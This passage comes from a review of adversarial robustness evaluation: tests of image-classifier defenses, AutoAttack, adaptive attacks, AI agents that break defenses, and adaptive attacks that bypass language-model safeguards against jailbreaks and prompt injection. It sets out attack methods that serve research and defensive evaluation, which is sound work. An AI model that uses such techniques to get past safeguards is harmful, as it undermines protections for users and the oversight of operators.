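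Popovic and colleagues tested adding noise to the weights of an adversarially trained network, using 100 ImageNet classes and a budget of 4/255. Under PGD, the network kept 50.9% accuracy without the noise and seemed to keep 60.6% with it. When they averaged the gradient over 25 random draws at each step, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.5%, so the noise had made the network less robust. Checking that PGD beat the single-step attack did not reveal the problem, because the noise had weakened both attacks and PGD was still stronger before the averaging, leaving 60.6% accuracy compared with 71.2% for the single-step attack.

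This is a good objection to the eight papers but a weaker one to the rules. As Popovic and colleagues acknowledge, the 2018 paper had warned that the signs might not cover every case of masked gradients. The 2019 paper calls its own checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" and asks researchers not to follow it blindly. It also tells them to average over a defense's randomness, which would have exposed this problem. Warning signs are strong evidence of a faulty attack, but researchers have only weak evidence that an attack is sound if they find none.

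A more direct way to test an attack is to give it something to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, modify the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then see whether the defender's own attack finds one:

1. Take a test image and create random variations of it, some well inside the perturbation budget and some at its edge.
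2. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last. Train a new last layer to give the image and its inner variations one label and the edge variations another. Skip the image if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
3. Run the defender's original attack on the modified network. Every edge variation is an adversarial example within the budget, so a good attack should find one.
4. Repeat this for many images. The attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of them.
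5. Try random search with about as many queries. If it does nearly as well as the attack, the test is too easy or the attack is poor.

The test has two versions for detectors. In one, the attack must find a planted example that the detector misses, and in the other, it must find an example that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both.

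Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses and flagged the evaluations of eleven. Other researchers had already broken nine of these, and Zimmermann's group broke the other two. For one of those two, the original attack found a planted example only 4% of the time, and the evaluation code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Fixing this and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect test score and cut the defense's accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less. The other defense paired a classifier with a detector, but its creators had attacked only the classifier. Attacking both reduced its robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

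The test missed two faulty evaluations. In the first, the defender's code attacked the label the model predicted instead of the true label, so the attack sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test couldn't reveal this because the modified network never makes mistakes on unaltered images. In the second, random search found the planted examples more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder.

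All thirteen defenses were weak, so these counts don't show how often the test would reject a sound evaluation of a robust model. Four of the stronger attacks that had broken these defenses also failed the test, so an imperfect attack can still refute a claim. Zimmermann and colleagues present passing the test as necessary but not sufficient. They compare an evaluation to a proof, which a critic can refute by finding an error in one line, even without a counterexample to the theorem. On this view, a defender whose attack fails the test has not yet given a reason to believe the defense works.

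### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Defenders who run these checks must still choose and tune the attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that defenders could get this wrong even when they tried to follow the 2019 guidelines. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning.

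Two of the attacks are improved versions of PGD. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size and can fail if that size is poorly chosen. The new versions start with a step twice the budget and check their progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, they halve the step and restart from the best image so far.

The usual loss can also fail. A network gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the network's decisions unchanged, but it can push the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. One of the two versions therefore uses a loss based on ratios of logits. In its simplest form, this is

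$$\text{loss}=-\frac{c-r}{m_1-m_3}$$

where $c$ is the logit of the correct class, $r$ is the highest logit among the other classes, and $m_1$ and $m_3$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the next two classes have 3 and 1, the loss is −(5−3)/(5−1), or −0.5. With logits of 500, 300 and 100 it is still −0.5, so rescaling no longer hides the gradient.

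AutoAttack's other two methods are FAB, which looks for the smallest change to an input that makes the model misclassify it, and Square Attack, a black-box random search. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for all but two of the models, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defense, not a definitive one.

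*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) made AutoAttack the standard test for a public leaderboard. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images where the earlier ones failed, so a model gets credit for an image only if it withstands all four. The leaderboard excludes models that have zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimization loop when classifying. These exclusions closely match the three kinds of obfuscated gradients identified in 2018. Croce and colleagues admit that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard, since randomness can sometimes improve robustness, but no standard attack works reliably on such models.

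AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of models that meet these conditions. It reduced one defense's accuracy from a claimed 52.4% to 18.5%, and much of the drop came from the black-box Square Attack. Croce and colleagues took that as a warning sign, ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and reduced accuracy to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks. The leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy found with any attack.

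That extra column determines which model ranks first. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench was an adversarially trained network from 2024 that used 300 million additional synthetic images. It classified 93.68% of natural images correctly and 73.71% under attack with a budget of 8/255. Adding an operation called MeanSparse to the same network gave a score of 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack using BPDA cut this to 73.10%, slightly below the original network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still describes the MeanSparse model as the most robust because its ranking uses the AutoAttack score alone.

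### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

A defense from 2024 shows why a good AutoAttack score isn't enough. Ensemble Everything Everywhere, by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, gives a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions. It then combines predictions from several of the network's layers using a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any one very confident prediction. Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

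An unusual reason to take these claims seriously was that when an attacker started from a blank image and pushed the model toward the label "cat", the result had catlike features. Robust models often behave this way, which suggested that the gradients were useful. But Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that the loss varied too erratically for gradient descent to work well. The original attack also found only 60% of the planted examples in the test devised by Zimmermann and colleagues.

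Zhang and colleagues then attacked models that they had trained with the published code:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Examples transferred from a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging over randomness as well | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and samples, and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
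| Better of two adaptive attacks for each image | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Running PGD for 500 steps beat AutoAttack, whose gradient-based attacks use 100 steps per run by default. The largest drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from crafting adversarial examples with CrossMax replaced by a plain average, then using them on the real defense. Every technique was already known. RobustBench would have excluded this defense for its randomness, so AutoAttack was being used on a kind of model for which its designers did not consider it reliable.

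The comparison is limited because Zhang and colleagues used 100 test images per dataset, which leaves the figures uncertain by a few points, and did not attack the model behind the 72% claim. The original paper's higher figures came from larger models, longer training and adversarial training, and its authors had not released those models. A version with adversarial training might keep more of its accuracy, but that would not show that the new method was responsible.

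The critics made a serious mistake too: their first version ran several attacks in a row and measured each one's budget from the previous attack's output instead of the original image. The total change could reach ten times the allowed budget, which broke the rule about staying within the threat model. Fort found the bug. The corrected PGD attack saves its final images, and a separate program checks them against the original images and the real defense. The corrected attack still removed most of the claimed robustness.

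### Image defenses in 2026

Zhang and colleagues recognize three approaches that work: adversarial training, certified defenses and randomized smoothing. Ensemble Everything Everywhere would have been a fourth if it had worked. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image, often about a thousand, and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. Carlini's 2021 list had two approaches because he counted smoothing as a certified defense.

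Adversarial training has made the most measurable progress. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the 2018 network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% under AutoAttack, about 30 points below the leader. The attacker's success rate has fallen from 56% to 26%, or from roughly $2^{-1}$ to $2^{-2}$ in Carlini's comparison with cryptography. This is a real improvement, but still far from what would be acceptable in other areas of security. The leading entries are adversarially trained networks or systems built on them, and the newest of these date from 2024. On CIFAR-100, the best entry on RobustBench reaches only 42.66%.

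Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel compared 184 RobustBench models with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design. For the L∞ threat model, the average drop in accuracy on ordinary images was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of the matches were approximate, and using only exact ones reduces the CIFAR-100 figure to 14 points. A company that rarely faces attacks may be better off with no defense than with one that lowers accuracy this much.

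Widely used AI systems remain easy to fool. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered images using ordinary PGD on publicly available models, then submitted them to commercial AI systems whose internals they could not see. In hundreds of attempts to make these systems misidentify people or miss prohibited content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. They did not test the adversarially trained classifiers at the top of RobustBench, so the result doesn't show that those are vulnerable. The attack relied on a way of transferring adversarial examples that researchers had proposed in 2016, so it needed no new algorithm.

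## Adaptive attacks: why trying to break one's own defense was not enough

An adaptive attacker studies a finished defense and designs an attack for it. The attacker decides what function to optimize, how to optimize it and which parts of the defense to work around, and might decide differently for another defense. Running twenty existing attacks isn't adaptive, however strong they are, because the same twenty could be run against any defense. Reusing an attack that broke an earlier defense isn't adaptive either. BPDA was adaptive when Athalye and colleagues used it to get past JPEG compression, but it isn't when a researcher copies their code and runs it on a defense whose gradients fail for some other reason.

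By 2020 defenders had largely accepted that they needed adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues reported that close to zero defenses were tested this way in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defenses to see whether the new norm had worked.

### Thirteen defenses and no new tools

All thirteen defenses had been accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conferences, and Tramèr and colleagues picked each to illustrate a different idea. They reported on every defense they had initially selected, not only the ones they broke. Ten of the papers had tried an adaptive attack, but all thirteen defenses still lost a substantial part of their claimed accuracy, and most did no better than a baseline model. Twelve of the teams behind the defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply. Because the sample was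 chosen for variety, we can't infer what share of all published defenses would fail, but the result does show that an attempted adaptive attack was poor evidence of robustness.

In 2018 Athalye and colleagues had needed new techniques such as BPDA. In 2020 known techniques were enough, and the successful attacks were simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. Tramèr and colleagues stayed as close as they could to plain gradient descent and added complexity only when that failed. They sorted what they learned into six themes:

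| Theme | Defenses it applied to |
|---|---|
| Attack the whole defense, or something close to it | 7 |
| Find the few components that matter and target those | 6 |
| Switch to an objective that is easier to optimize | 6 |
| Make sure a higher loss really means a better attack | 5 |
| Try other optimization methods or better settings | 5 |
| Use a strong attack when adding adversarial training | 3 |

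No theme covers much more than half the defenses, which supports their view that no single strategy would have broken them all.

Some of the faults were small. One defense, based on error-correcting codes, passed its outputs through log(exp(y)). This is mathematically equal to y, but computing it made the gradients unstable, and attacks succeeded once the operation was removed. Another paper reported that its own attacks on MNIST with a budget of 0.5 did not reduce accuracy to zero. No classifier can withstand that budget, so the result was evidence that the attacks were not working.

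### k-Winners-Take-All

Each layer of an ordinary network computes a list of numbers and typically sets the negative ones to zero. The defense called k-Winners-Take-All instead keeps the k largest numbers in the list and sets the rest to zero:

$$\phi_k(y)_j=\begin{cases}y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With k = 2, the list (0.90, 0.50, 0.49, 0.10) becomes (0.90, 0.50, 0, 0). If a slight change to the image raises the third number to 0.51, the result is (0.90, 0, 0.51, 0), and the next layer receives a quite different input. Switches like this throughout the network make its output jump. The defense's creators intended this. Two years after the ICLR study, they proposed gradient masking as the defense itself, writing that their function "purposely invalidates the neural network model's gradient".

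Tramèr and colleagues moved an image in a random direction and plotted the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score of any other class. Even when they changed the input by no more than 0.1%, the gap stayed roughly level between repeated jumps. The gradient gives only the slope of the current plateau, so it can't show which way the jumps lead. The defense's creators had run their attacks for 20 to 40 steps. With 400 steps of PGD, the loss still swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.

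The creators had also tried examples transferred from an independently trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. But even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they couldn't refute the claim of 50.0% accuracy for the version with adversarial training.

The remedy was to average over nearby points, much as Uesato and colleagues had done in 2018. On a staircase the slope is zero on every step, yet the average height over a stretch several steps long rises steadily as that stretch moves up. An attacker can do the same with the loss L, by adding random noise δ with standard deviation σ to the image:

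$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[L(x+\delta)\big]=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\Big[\big(L(x+\delta)-L(x-\delta)\big)\,\delta\Big]$$

The right-hand side needs only values of the loss, so it captures the jumps that the ordinary gradient misses. (Tramèr and colleagues describe estimating the gradient from such differences, but their printed formula averages gradients at the nearby points, which looks like a mistake.) The jumps go down as well as up, so the attacker needs many samples. Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 at each of 100 steps, with noise as large as the perturbation budget of 8/255. The attack took a lot of computation, about two million evaluations per image, but no new idea.

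Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for the ordinary network and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues keeps about 44% accuracy under the same perturbation limit, so adding k-Winners-Take-All apparently removed the benefit of adversarial training. The likely cause is that the attack used during training was weak, as with thermometer encoding.

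### The wrong objective

Against the detector proposed in "The Odds are Odd", the attackers had to change what they were optimizing. It adds random noise to an image and checks how far the logits, the network's raw class scores, move. Its creators assumed that noise would disturb adversarial examples more than natural images. They tested it with PGD combined with EOT, the averaging method from earlier attacks on randomized defenses, and still claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks.

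Tramèr and colleagues split the detector's score into two parts. One is large when noise often changes the network's answer, and the other is large when the network is unusually confident without noise. An attack that makes the smallest successful change produces an input close to another class, where noise easily changes the answer. PGD produces inputs on which the network's confidence is abnormally high. Adding EOT makes the answer stable under noise but leaves the confidence too high, so the detector still catches these inputs.

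They instead chose a natural image from another class and altered the input until its logits matched that image's. The detector then caught 17% of the attacks, or 10% in a version with ten kinds of noise. When they also averaged this objective over the noise, the detector caught none. The defenders had borrowed a sound technique but applied it to an objective that this detector was built to detect.

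### Why the same failures came back

Carlini had expected to find that defenses had "undeniably" improved. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, a post published alongside the study, Carlini (2020) was glad that people were now trying to break their own work, but troubled that the defenses failed in basically the same way as before. Some papers had argued at length that their results did not come from making optimization harder, but Carlini concluded that in every case they did.

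Carlini had already used the label "cargo cult evaluations" in his 2019 keynote on progress. The phrase comes from the physicist Richard Feynman's "cargo cult science", research that copies the outward form of science without what makes it work. "Going through the motions is insufficient", Carlini warned in the slides. He also divided defenses into those that existing attacks can break and those that need new attacks. All thirteen belonged to the first group. Breaking them achieved little by the keynote's standard, which was how much researchers learn, and Carlini conceded that they held no deep new lesson. Tramèr and colleagues tried to make the exercise more instructive by describing their false starts and setting problems for the reader.

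Carlini gave three causes. Evaluation is hard, especially for people trained in machine learning who haven't learned to think like attackers. There are too few qualified reviewers. And each major conference receives between fifty and a hundred defense papers. If each of 75 submissions had an independent 5% chance of reaching no reviewer who could judge its evaluation, the chance of this happening to at least one would be $1-0.95^{75}$, or about 98%.

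The remaining cause is incentives. Someone who has spent six months building a defense gains nothing by breaking it, because conferences rarely publish negative results. Carlini did not accuse anyone of evaluating badly on purpose. Defenders have limited time, and nobody requires them to spend it on an attack that would make their paper unpublishable if it succeeded. This explanation is an experienced insider's opinion, not a measured result, but it fits the thirteen cases well. All thirteen teams shared their code, which they would have been less likely to do if they were hiding something.

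Carlini also blamed reviewers for rewarding overclaiming. In his experience, they rejected defenses that did not promise high accuracy under every threat model, and papers that did promise this were wrong. He wanted conferences to accept modest results under restricted threat models. Defenders could then limit what the attacker may do, but they still couldn't choose which attack to face within those limits. Cascade adversarial training supports his view, since its claims were small enough to hold up in 2018. But Carlini admitted he had no solution to the wider problem.

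### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

If defenders lack the time or the motive to attack their own work, a program could do it for them. Tramèr and colleagues had ruled this out, writing that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". But Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) argued in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* that these attacks consist of reusable parts. They wrote a program that tailors an attack to each defense by searching through combinations of parts that people have given it. On 24 defenses, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack for ten models, and did about as well or slightly better on the rest.

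Language models can write new code, so they are a better test of the claim. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the code of 75 defenses and asked for adversarial images within a fixed budget. An agent succeeded if it cut accuracy to less than half its normal level. Twenty-four of the defenses came from a self-study course that presents known defenses in clean, simple code. The other 51 came from real research code. To find them, the team started with more than 600,000 papers and kept the defenses it could get to run.

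An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defenses. (The paper's own counts for the real ones vary between six and nine of 51.) The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defenses. The agents worked in four stages, which shows where the newer model got stuck:

| Stage | Real defenses that passed | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
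| Run the defense correctly | 31 of 51 | 20 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 | 9 |
| Take one useful gradient step | 13 | 9 |
| Complete an iterative attack | 11 | 2 |

Half of the forty failures came before the agents had really started the attack. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, largely because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. These are software engineering failures and give little evidence about whether a machine can design an adaptive attack. The later stages are more relevant, and there the agent never found the right fix when a defense had obfuscated gradients and PGD made no progress.

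The success rates were higher in the conference version of the paper, where Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses and a combination of agents broke 37%. These models are now more than a year old, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models can do. By 2026, AI agents were also designing new attacks. In *Claudini*, agents with access to more than thirty earlier attack algorithms for language models produced new ones that outperformed them.

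The evidence therefore supports only part of the claim from 2020. No fixed procedure has replaced adaptive attacks, as AutoAttack's poor results against Ensemble Everything Everywhere confirmed. But an agent that studies a defense, tries an attack and revises it is doing what Tramèr and colleagues did by hand, and their study does not show that a person has to do it.

### The same mistake in other fields

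In model inversion, an attacker uses a trained model to reconstruct its training data, such as a recognizable face of someone in a face classifier's training set. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, found that defenses were often tested with one standard attack at its published settings. They kept the trained models fixed, changed the attack's loss function and raised its learning rate tenfold. They then measured how often a separate classifier recognized the reconstructed face as the right person.

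On a set of celebrity photographs, the attack's success rate against a defense called NegLS rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. Against another, Trap-MID, it rose from 40.1% to 87.3%, which is more than the 82.3% that the standard attack achieved with no defense at all. The creators of NegLS had tried adaptive attacks, including a higher learning rate and the same replacement loss, but hadn't tried the two together. Something very similar happened with the thirteen image defenses, and the study that broke those has no authors in common with Smith and colleagues' paper.

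Their results were uneven, though. On a second set of faces, the rate for NegLS rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%. The new attacks also worked better on the undefended model, reaching 96.9% on the first set, so several defenses still offered some protection compared with having none.

Some researchers now run the adaptive test themselves. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) covers defenses for AI agents that view web pages whose images may have been altered by whoever supplied the content. Against an attacker who didn't know the defense, JPEG compression left 40.0% accuracy and added noise left 39.6%. An attacker who knew the defense cut these to 8.3% and 12.1%. The figures are rough because the test used only 60 pages, but the drop is too large to be sampling error. The same kind of defense had failed for a similar reason eight years earlier, when BPDA defeated JPEG compression on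 ImageNet.

The pattern also appeared in language model safeguards, which are meant to stop users from obtaining harmful content or to stop outsiders from planting instructions in material the model reads. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested twelve such defenses with adaptive attacks. The attacks bypassed most of the defenses more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero for the majority.

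Researchers may find this problem harder to correct for language models than for images. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that work on language models lacks what made image defenses testable. Images have correct labels and a limit, ε, on how much an attacker may change them, whereas "harmful" text has no formal definition and there is no natural limit on what an attacker may write. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, so a defense that filters outputs in much the same way as the judge can score almost perfectly without being secure. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce.

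Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the revised paper a blunter title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They answer several objections. One is that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones, and that they could define toy problems for language models too. Another is that stopping a model from ever producing certain content may be easier than making it classify every image correctly. To this, they reply that the same content can take many forms, so "never" is hard to define and test.

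The objection that newer models are harder to attack weakens the new title more. Rando and colleagues accept that this may generally be true, but they attribute it to fewer ordinary failures and say that resistance to the worst attacks has barely improved. Their claim still allows for some progress, and a company whose users rarely meet a determined attacker might care more about the ordinary failures.

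Their recommendation is close to Carlini's from 2020. They want researchers to state in each paper whether they are studying a real security risk or aiming at scientific understanding. In security work, a demonstrated attack can be valuable even if nobody can define the harm exactly. For scientific work, they recommend small, formal problems on which researchers can measure progress. They acknowledge that the best-known of these, robustness to small changes in an image, remains largely unsolved.
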